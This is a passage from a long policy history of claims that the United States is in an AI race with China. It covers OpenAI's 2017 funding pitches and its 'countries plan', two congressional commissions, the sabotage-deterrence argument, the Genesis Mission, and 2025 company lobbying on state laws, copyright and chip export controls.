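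Altman's reputation also leaves it unclear whether he invented the claim. Farrow told WNYC Studios that most of the people they interviewed felt they could not rely on what Altman said, even about small things. Former colleagues had compiled long lists of alleged deceptions. This record makes invention more likely than it would be for someone known to be scrupulous, but people who are often inaccurate also repeat rumours they sincerely believe. The officials did not have this record in 2017.

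Altman's repetition of the claim is more telling. By the later meetings, officials had asked him for evidence, and he had been unable to give any. If the magazine's account is right, he knew by then that he could not support the claim but kept making it while asking for money. That is threat inflation, whatever he believed about China, but it doesn't prove that he lied. Cooper, who had seen the Japanese project for himself, is a clearer case.

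### The countries plan

In the same year, OpenAI's leaders discussed another way to get money from governments. Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, had presented ideas for avoiding an international arms race in AI. According to the magazine, Brockman suggested instead that the company could make money from the rivalry between powers such as China and Russia, perhaps by getting them to bid against each other. Hedley recalled the reasoning as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not AI?" Staff came to call the proposal the "countries plan".

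Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund the company. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if neither had. Clark said such a funding scheme "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI offers its technology to two governments at a price of 1. If only one government has the technology, it gains an advantage worth 3 and the other loses 3. If both have it, the advantages cancel out.

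| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | A loses 1, B loses 1 | A gains 2, B loses 3 |
| **A does not pay** | A loses 3, B gains 2 | Neither gains or loses |

A should pay whatever B does. If B pays, A loses 1 by paying instead of 3, and if B does not pay, A gains 2 by paying. The same reasoning applies to B, so both pay. Each ends up worse off by 1 than if OpenAI had never made the offer, and OpenAI collects 2.

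Now suppose that governments care less about getting ahead, so that being the only one with the technology is worth just 0.5. If B does not pay, A would lose 0.5 by paying, so it should not pay. If B does pay, A should still pay to avoid losing 3. A's best choice now depends on whether it believes B will pay, so the company gains by persuading each government that the other has already started.

A race claim has the same effect on a single government. Under both the countries plan and Altman's reported claim, an official would have felt that refusing OpenAI was dangerous because of what a rival was doing. China would have been a customer in the plan, whereas Altman reportedly claimed it had its own programme. No source says that either led to the other.

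OpenAI disputes the story. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the company as calling the magazine's description "ridiculous" and saying that at most "ideas were batted around at a high level" about how to encourage cooperation between nations. Brockman also says he was not serious. Marantz recalled that one of OpenAI's defences was that it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

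The evidence is stronger for the countries plan than for the China claim. Hedley and Clark gave their names, the reporters saw documents from the time, and executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. The executives dropped the plan later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. A junior researcher remembered thinking at a company meeting that the plan was insane. Clark now runs policy at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, so he has some interest in embarrassing his old employer, but the documents do not depend on his memory.

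Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had given an earlier version of the story. Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he had heard "from multiple people" about a plan for a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. This was a secondhand account, and OpenAI had fired him. His account shows that the story was circulating inside OpenAI well before 2026, but it may not be independent confirmation, because his sources could be the same people who later spoke to the magazine.

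### What OpenAI told Congress in 2018

On 18 April 2018 Clark testified for OpenAI before a House subcommittee on information technology. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark 2018) does not mention China and contains no request for money for OpenAI. Clark wanted America to stay in the lead, but his proposals were about universities, standards of conduct and measurement.

He asked for more funded doctoral places in AI, including for foreign students. The University of California, Berkeley had received 2,229 applications for such places in 2018 and admitted 46. He also suggested more government competitions, like those DARPA ran, and money for retraining workers. More doctoral students would have given OpenAI more people to hire, but would have helped Google just as much.

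Clark complained mainly that the government did not know enough about AI. He wanted one agency, possibly the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to lead in measuring it. He also suggested that Congress might revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on technical subjects until 1995. He told the members that the best way to get a correct view of a subject was to learn about it themselves rather than depend on well-meaning witnesses like him. Such knowledge would have helped an official facing Altman's claim the year before.

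He attached OpenAI's new charter, in which the company worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, so its worry about a race was consistent with wanting money to keep up in one.

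The difference between the two messages does not prove that Altman's was false. If he had heard about a secret Chinese programme, an open hearing would have been the wrong place to discuss it. Clark may not have known what Altman had told the officials. The company's plans had also changed by then. In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should give governments "trusted, unbiased policy advice", because they often mistrusted what companies recommended. He also wanted to make clear that OpenAI would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". But China's public plan would have been a natural thing for Clark to mention if OpenAI had wanted Congress to see a race. By December 2024 the company was writing that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI", and it repeated this theme throughout its later lobbying.

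### Whether any federal money followed

There is no public sign that the government gave OpenAI any of the billions, and no date was ever set for the "government project" in Brockman's email. According to OpenAI's own account in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling a digital currency to the public, then abandoned the idea. In March 2019 they set up a company whose investors could make a limited profit, and private investors supplied the billions.

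In the 1980s, DARPA got its billion dollars by citing a threat its own leaders doubted, so a weak claim can succeed. But Kahn and Cooper had an agency, a detailed programme and a congressional aide who told them to spend more, while Altman had a laboratory of 55 people and was talking to officials whose job included asking how he knew. The officials' doubts may have stopped his request, though it might have failed anyway. There is no public evidence that it reached anyone who could have approved billions.

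OpenAI has since earned money as a government supplier, including through a deal with the Pentagon in early 2026. In November 2025, a day after an OpenAI executive suggested that the government might help finance AI infrastructure, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes him as adding that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

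## Two American commissions that adopted the race, 2018 to 2025

Since Sam Altman warned officials about China in 2017, two advisory commissions have told Congress that the United States is in a race with China over AI. The first wanted far more federal spending on AI of every kind, and the second asked for an AGI Manhattan Project. Officials could ask Altman how he knew, but a commission's claim is harder to question in that way because Congress sets up commissions to find the facts.

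### Eric Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence law of August 2018 and asked it to consider how the United States could keep a technological advantage. The idea of a contest was therefore in the commission's instructions from the start. Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the other three. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, who had run Google from 2001 to 2011.

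Several commissioners worked for companies that sold computing to the government and stood to gain if the armed forces bought more AI. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI work in Google's cloud division. While they served, Oracle and Amazon were suing over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, which went to Microsoft. The Pentagon later cancelled it, and in December 2022 it divided a replacement worth up to $9 billion among all four companies. The commission had closed by then, and nobody has shown that its work affected the award.

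Schmidt advised Google's parent company until early 2020 and owned billions of dollars' worth of its shares. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule. Commissioners had to disclose their holdings to the government, but the government did not publish the forms, so the public could not compare Schmidt's advice with his investments.

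At first the commission met in private. In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for access to the commission's records and meetings. Government lawyers argued that the commission did not have to release records because it was not an agency. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December. The lawyers then argued that because the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, which would have to meet in public. McFadden rejected this too in June 2020, and the commission opened its meetings. By then it had sent Congress an interim report and a first set of recommendations.

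The final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long. The commissioners wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They cited China's research, its talent and its published plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they warned that most of the best chips came from Taiwan, 110 miles from the Chinese coast. Readers could check nearly all of this, unlike Altman's claim. The forecast concerned AI in general, and the commissioners did not claim to have found a Chinese programme to build AGI. They wrote that the race for AI was unlike the race to the Moon because AI is not a single breakthrough.

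The commissioners proposed doubling civilian spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, and having the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research. In a covering letter, Schmidt and his vice-chairman, the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, wrote that they expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years.

Congress mostly took up the commission's cheaper ideas, and never approved anything close to $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. The defence law of January 2021, which drew on the commission's early recommendations, set up a White House office to coordinate AI policy and a task force to plan shared computing for university researchers. In August 2022 Congress also approved about $52 billion for making and researching chips, which the commission had urged. But the chip subsidies had other sponsors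 too. Michael Kuiken, then an adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, recalls in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that he was working on the legislation in 2018 and 2019, before the commission had reported.

The commission's defenders have a reasonable case. China had published its ambitions, so the commission did not invent them. Most people who understood advanced AI worked for companies with an interest in it. Congress knew the commissioners' affiliations when it chose them, and they followed the disclosure rules. Some of their proposals, such as tighter controls on selling chip-making equipment to China, did little for their own employers. These points defend what the commissioners wrote about China better than the spending they proposed, because a senator could accept that China wanted to lead in AI and still want budget advice from someone with no financial interest in selling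 cloud computing.

After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue its work. The project's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) cites the commission's final report in support of regular comparisons between American and rival technology. An office that made such comparisons would help officials check claims of a race, if it did not depend on the people making those claims.

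### Aschenbrenner's essays

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* brought the call for an AGI Manhattan Project to a wide audience in June 2024. Aschenbrenner is the former OpenAI researcher who had heard about the plan for a bidding war between governments. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) recounts that he had criticised OpenAI's security in an internal memo before the company fired him, allegedly for leaking information.

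Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. He estimated that each was growing roughly threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year and would grow 10,000-fold in four years. He thought this made AGI plausible by 2027. He argued that AI systems would then take over AI research and soon produce superintelligence. At that point, the US government would realise what was happening and take control of the work, probably in 2027 or 2028.

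Unlike Altman, who reportedly claimed that China already had a Manhattan Project for AGI, Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese laboratories were behind and that China's easiest route was to steal models and methods from poorly guarded American companies. He also thought China could build power stations faster than the United States, and its record of building them was public. He expected Beijing to make an all-out effort once it understood what AGI meant, but this was his prediction of what a superpower would do if it came to share his view of AGI.

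He also announced an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to profit if others shared his expectations. Ivanka Trump recommended the essays online in September 2024, two months before her father won the election.

If theft is the main danger, a faster American programme could make matters worse, because there would be more to steal. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, accept this. After spending a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a national superintelligence project could work, they conclude that until American laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose." They still want the government to start building secure sites at once, because construction would take years.

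Harris and Harris also write that the race to superintelligence "is already on". Their evidence is a set of Chinese infrastructure investments worth about $250 billion, adjusted for lower Chinese prices, which they say "could be viewed" as the first move in a national strategy. The investments could also be ordinary data-centre construction. Their evidence of spying is stronger because it includes a criminal case against a former Google engineer, but much of the rest comes from unnamed sources.

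### The recommendation of November 2024

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is permanent and older than Schmidt's commission. Congress created it in 2000, while debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to report on what trade with China meant for national security. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members. Each year they usually hold six hearings and publish a report of about 800 pages.

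The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report, and they listed this among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations.

The commissioners asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to provide the money. They also wanted the secretary of defence to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that determines whose orders American suppliers must fill first. Nvidia, for example, would have to fill a DX-rated order for chips before filling orders from private customers. The commissioners did not say how much the programme should cost or who should run it.

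The commission also did not say clearly what the program should build. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. The wording also varied. The USCC's *Recommendations*, on the commission's website, says AGI would "usurp" the sharpest minds rather than surpass them.

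### The evidence in the report

Any evidence that China was racing to AGI should have been in the USCC's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its long account of Chinese AI has hundreds of endnotes but never mentions AGI, a term that appears only in the recommendation. The chapter's main evidence concerns AI more generally.

| Subject | What the commission reported | What it suggests about a race to AGI |
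|---|---|---|
| Official plans | A 2017 plan to lead in AI by 2030, and a 2024 initiative to combine AI with the "real economy" | The state wants to lead, and talks mostly about industry |
| Chips | More than $150 billion of state-led investment since 2014, with Chinese firms still about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors | The state is making a large effort, but chips have many uses |
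| Computing power | A target of 50% more national capacity between 2023 and 2025 | More capacity would help an AGI programme and every other user |
| Models | About 50 companies building models, one to two years behind American ones by most insiders' estimates | Many firms are competing with one another |
| Researchers | 12% of the world's elite AI researchers working in China in 2022, up from under 3% in 2019 | China could staff a serious programme |
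| Armed forces | 119 AI contracts among almost 2,000 military contracts in 2020, most of them for autonomous vehicles or for intelligence and surveillance | The military was buying tools for particular jobs |

The evidence on chips and computing power best supports the commission's case. China was building a national network to pool the capacity of its data centres, with about $6.2 billion from the government and more than $28 billion from other investors. A state would need something like this to build AGI, but it could also need it to make factories more efficient, and officials described the network as support for the digital economy.

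Other details fit poorly with a crash programme. Robin Li, the head of the Chinese technology company Baidu, complained in July 2024 that China had too many large language models and was wasting computing power on them. At least 16 local governments were giving companies coupons for subsidised computing, whereas a government with a single goal and a shortage of good chips would have taken the chips from most of the companies building models. Regulators also made developers test their chatbots with 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that the answers were politically safe, a burden that a government in a race would be unlikely to impose.

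The commissioners noted that China had built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national programme called Project 596. This shows that the Chinese state can run a crash programme, but not that it had started one for AGI.

The commission may have seen secret evidence, since it receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex. Its public, incomplete list of briefing topics for 2024 included Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI.

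### What the commissioners said when asked

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI," a claim the chapter did not make. ThePrint carried the Reuters story. Helberg was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He knew the commission's evidence well, having given an opening statement at the hearing behind the chapter, the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). He did not reply when a journalist asked him to support the claim.

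Kuiken, who had by then joined the commission, gave a different reason. He told Axios, in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that he had proposed the idea himself. He said he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to tell them "suddenly, one day" that China was further ahead than they had thought.

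Kuiken argues for insurance, so his case does not require China to be racing, and it has some merit. Two months after the report appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with a model close to the best of theirs. But DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to use, so this did not expose a secret project. The commissioners also did not say what their proposed programme would cost. And if officials should act before the agencies find a Chinese project, then failing to find one can never count against the programme. Kuiken had seen very sensitive intelligence when he worked for Schumer. If it had included a Chinese AGI project, he would hardly have needed to ask his colleagues to assume a surprise.

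Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged that the country would have to confront risks along the way, but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice-chairman in 2025, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

Kuiken later told ChinaTalk that he had worked on the recommendation with Helberg and Cliff Sims, a former Trump aide, and that they had been "way ahead of the curve". The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that a few trillion dollars of private capital had done the job without the government. In the same conversation, another commissioner, Leland Miller, praised the commission's staff for telling commissioners when the evidence did not support a statement. The staff's checking may be why the chapter never claims that China is racing to AGI.

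### What critics found

Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, thought the recommendation read as if it had been inserted into the report. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, he guessed that some of the people behind the report had floated the idea to see how the public would react. Kuiken's account partly supports him, since three commissioners did the work, but the other nine also voted for the report.

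Ball mainly objected that the commissioners had not justified such a large proposal. A DX rating would give the government priority for chips, data centres and even electrical transformers, though it would not let the government seize companies' property. The government might also spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The commissioners did not consider whether the leading companies would have to merge, or whether their many foreign employees could work on the project. Ball also doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb. He thought AGI might be more like electricity, which every army needs but nobody would develop through a secret project to make a handful of weapons.

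He also warned that the United States might lose a race between governments. He quoted the analyst Dylan Patel, who believed that China could build an enormous data centre in six months and fill it with chips if its leaders chose to, but that they had not yet tried. If Patel was right, an American crash programme could prompt China to start the very effort the programme was meant to beat.

Some of Ball's doubts have not held up. He expected the next generation of large models to disappoint and questioned whether anyone would need data centres costing $100 billion. Companies have since spent on that scale, and their models have improved quickly. But private investors supplied the money, which weakens the case for the commission's programme.

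The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for anything to support Helberg's claim and found nothing. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he also listed technical mistakes. The commissioners referred to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. These mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the pages on AI before the commission asked Congress for a wartime effort. They are little evidence about China, and they don't show that the commissioners were wrong to think AGI matters.

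A commission whose job is to study China had spent months looking at Chinese AI and found no AGI programme to cite. This is weak evidence against the claim, because the staff were surveying four technologies, mostly from published sources, and were not looking for a secret laboratory.

The commission has since described a different danger. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but focuses on Chinese manufacturing. As Chinese manufacturers use cheap, openly available models, they collect industrial data that can improve their AI, and they need fewer of the advanced chips that America restricts. If China's advantage lies there, an American programme to reach AGI first would not remove it. The commission may also have returned to the subject of AGI in one of its main recommendations for 2025, which concerns competition in advanced technology and is classified.

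### The threat of sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, written with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies and the Pentagon. They feared that a race to superintelligence could lead to dangerous conflict between the superpowers, according to Nusca (2025) in *The problem with a ‘Manhattan Project’ for AGI*.

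Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start their argument from the rival's point of view. Suppose China learns that the United States is close to superintelligence. If the project succeeds, America may be able to dominate China permanently. If the Americans lose control of what they build, China may suffer along with everyone else. China could not tolerate either outcome, so it has a reason to stop the project first. It could begin with spies and cyberattacks to sabotage the training of a model, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres. A project large enough to win the race would be impossible to hide. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

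Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose that China would lose 100 if an American project succeeded, and that sabotage would cut the chance of success to 20% but cost China 40 in retaliation. If China thinks the project has a 50% chance, sabotage saves it 30 on average:

(0.5 − 0.2) × 100 = 30

This is less than 40, so China holds back. If Washington then announces a crash programme and China raises its estimate to 80%, sabotage saves China 60, so it attacks.

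Sabotage may not work well enough to deter anyone. A developer can keep copies of a model and move the training to another site, so an attack might delay the project by only a few months. The attacker also has to know when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but deterrence by sabotage requires a state to attack first, based on what it believes is happening inside a building. An official in Beijing who believed a false report of an American breakthrough could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how they would respond, making projects more transparent and building data centres far from cities.

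The argument applies to private companies as well as to a Manhattan Project. If superintelligence threatens China's survival, it does so whether the Department of Energy or Google builds it. If the United States refused to start a government programme, its effort would look less hostile, but China would still have a reason to sabotage the companies.

Harris and Harris also expect Chinese sabotage but draw the opposite conclusion. They want a heavily protected American project and operations to disrupt similar projects abroad. China could take those operations as proof that the race is real.

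Schmidt's views had changed less than the contrast between his commission and this paper suggests. His commission had never proposed a secret programme for AGI, and in 2025 he still wanted America to compete, with more chip manufacturing at home and a secure supply of drones. He had by then founded a company that made military drones. In 2021 he had written mainly about the danger of falling behind, but by 2025 he also saw danger in trying to get decisively ahead. In August 2025 he argued in a *New York Times* article with the researcher Selina Xu that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with AGI while China was putting existing AI to use.

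Wang shifted more quickly. In January 2025, six weeks before the paper came out, he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that America must win "the AI war".

### The Genesis Mission

Congress did not set up the programme that the USCC had asked for. On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an order that borrowed the commission's language, calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The order's passage about a race for dominance in AI names no rival. The accompanying White House release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), made a more peaceful comparison, citing the Apollo moon programme as the inspiration.

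The Genesis Mission has a different purpose from the commission's project. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The mission puts the department in charge of a computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* describes how researchers are to use the platform to train models on the data and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

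| | What the USCC asked for | The Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To reach AGI first | To speed up science with AI |
| Who does the work | AI, cloud and data centre companies under long contracts | National laboratories and research teams, with companies as partners |
| Money | A new programme funded by Congress | Commitments from federal agencies, with requests to Congress for more |
| Priority for equipment | A DX rating | None in the order |

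A better platform for science could still help someone build AGI, since automating research is part of what Aschenbrenner expected AGI to do. The companies could also learn from working with the laboratories. But nobody running the mission is assigned to reach AGI before China, and the mission's success or failure will be weak evidence of whether the commission's idea would have worked.

By 22 July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which covered 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The Department of Energy's announcement the same day, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), grouped the projects under energy, basic science and national security. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money and had one aim, whereas the Genesis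 Mission divides a smaller sum among hundreds of research teams.

The department made further awards on 8 October. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported that they included $159 million for larger, second-phase projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. The awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described the work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", two weeks after Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Someone who read only that phrase might think the department had begun the commission's project after all.

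By the Genesis Mission's first anniversary, its director, Darío Gil, had spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He was also disputing reports that his office had diverted other scientists' research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

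## China in the lobbying of AI companies, 2025 and 2026

The USCC wanted Congress to pay companies to build AGI. By 2025 private investors were paying for most of that work, and the companies mainly asked Washington to change rules. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that reasons through a problem before answering. The White House science office then invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described technology companies using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies. Just Security found the same few themes across the submissions, including energy, export controls and pre-emption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws.

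OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all wanted America to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about what that required.

| Company | Claim about China | Main requests | What the company stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chinese developers are close behind and can ignore copyright and American state laws | Relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted work, help with data centres and power | Fewer legal risks and cheaper construction |
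| Anthropic | American controls keep the best chips from China and slow it down | Tighter controls on chips | Weaker Chinese competitors, at little cost to a company that buys chips |
| Nvidia | China will use its own chips if it cannot buy American ones | Looser controls on chips | Billions of dollars in sales |

### OpenAI's letter to the White House

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, began the company's letter of 13 March by quoting Trump's January order on American dominance in AI. He then wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The sentence could be misread as saying that Beijing had a deadline for AGI, but the date matches the one in China's 2017 plan, which covers AI in general. Lehane did not repeat the claim, reportedly made by Altman in 2017, that China had an AGI programme.

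Lehane described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He gave no evidence of the subsidies, or that officials decide what DeepSeek works on. He argued instead that Chinese law obliges the company to hand over user data on demand, and that the Communist Party could compel it to tamper with its models. These are good reasons to keep DeepSeek's software out of a power station, but a government can have such power over a company without directing its research.

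Lehane was more careful about what R1 could do, calling its reasoning "at best on par with several US models". He concluded that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". R1 was much better evidence than the rumours of 2017 because anyone could download and test it. Only months earlier, the USCC had reported that most insiders put Chinese models one to two years behind, which suggests that Lehane was also right that the lead was narrowing.

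His first request was for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. He pointed out that a state can enforce its laws more easily against an American company than a Chinese one, so the laws would burden only the American side. That is a fair point about models that people can download from abroad. But the bills were only proposals, and most state bills never become law. He named one bill, California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. In return for the relief, companies would work with the federal government on testing on a "purely voluntary and optional basis".

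Lehane also asked the government to defend AI training as "fair use", the legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and Americans could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over." OpenAI had an interest in this because the *New York Times* was suing it for copyright infringement. Lehane did not consider letting companies use the material if they paid for it, as OpenAI already did with some publishers. Paying would reduce OpenAI's profits, but it would not necessarily leave American models with less data than Chinese ones.

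### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission a week before OpenAI. The company expected that AI systems could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. Although R1 had come out six weeks earlier, Anthropic argued that controls on chips had "effectively constrained" rival states from making significant advances. It urged the government to tighten those controls.

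Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, later explained how R1 fitted the argument in written answers to a House committee (U.S. Congress, 2025). He noted that DeepSeek had reported training R1's base model on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek had probably bought them before the October 2023 rules stopped their sale to China. On this reading, DeepSeek developed R1 using chips sold through a gap in the controls that the government had since closed.

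Anthropic also wanted the US government to restrict exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China and that the existing rules did not cover. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But developers increasingly improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. This requires generating a lot of text, which the H20 does very well.

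Anthropic was also worried about smuggling. Under a rule of January 2025, buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 H100 chips (roughly $40 million worth) without a review. Sixty buyers ordering just under the limit could together acquire more than 100,000 chips, enough for a very large data centre. Anthropic asked for a lower limit, more money for the officials who enforce the controls, and anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries. Its founders also took the case to people likely to welcome it. Axios (2025) reported that Clark and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were to meet Trump administration officials and the House committee on China.

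Tighter controls would hurt Chinese competitors and do little harm to Anthropic. Anthropic also asked the government to require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. This request was less convenient for Anthropic, though the burden would have been small because it already ran such tests. OpenAI was asking for a voluntary system at the same time. Anthropic supported its request with its tests of R1, which had answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself was capable enough to be a danger.

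Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, drew the opposite conclusion about chips. "Export control was a failure," he said in May 2025 (Dyos (2025), *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). The month before, the government had required export licences for the H20, and Nvidia had warned of a $5.5 billion write-down. A week after Huang's remark, the company reported a loss of $4.5 billion (Fortune (2025)). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang criticizes US curbs on AI chip sales* (2025) quotes him as saying, "Chinese AI researchers will use their own chips." He said they would settle for the second-best and that local companies were very determined. Nvidia argued that the H20 controls had not stopped China's progress and had only stifled American leadership (Tom's Hardware).

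Judging whether the controls worked requires knowing how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited American chips. R1 shows only how good they were with a limited number, so both companies could use it as evidence.

Huang's argument about the future is stronger. A ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have to win from Nvidia, and they can use the revenue to improve their chips. How much this matters depends on when AGI arrives. The USCC had estimated that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. If that was right, and powerful AI came as early as Anthropic expected, the controls would have most of their effect before Chinese chips caught up. If AGI is 20 years away, America might give up its hold on the Chinese market for a temporary advantage.

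### The Senate hearing and the "Electron Gap"

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate commerce committee at a hearing on winning the AI race with China. Senator Ted Cruz asked him how close China was. Altman replied that America's lead was hard to judge but was "not a huge amount of time" (Goldman 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*). He wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". DeepSeek's R1 model supported his cautious answer to Cruz. Goldman found the senators largely friendly and deferential. Intelligence officials, by contrast, had pressed Altman for evidence in 2017.

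In 2023 Altman had asked Congress for a new federal agency to license and audit AI models. R1 could explain part of his change of position, since a licence that delays American companies is a greater disadvantage when a rival is close behind. But OpenAI had also changed, with nearly a fifth of its staff now working in sales. The day before the hearing, it had announced an international expansion of Stargate, its $500 billion data centre project.

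OpenAI made its best-documented claim about China in September 2025, in *Electrons Are Destiny*, a blueprint for data centres and the power to run them. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. It also had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, while the United States had none. OpenAI called the difference the "Electron Gap". In March, Anthropic had proposed that the United States build 50 gigawatts for its whole AI industry by 2027, less than an eighth of what China added in 2024.

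Most of China's new generating capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their maximum output. It also had to supply factories, homes and electric cars. The figures are good evidence that a shortage of electricity is unlikely to hold back Chinese AI, but they are not evidence of an AGI programme, and OpenAI did not present them that way. They also support Anthropic's case, because a country with plenty of power and too few good chips has the most to gain from more chips.

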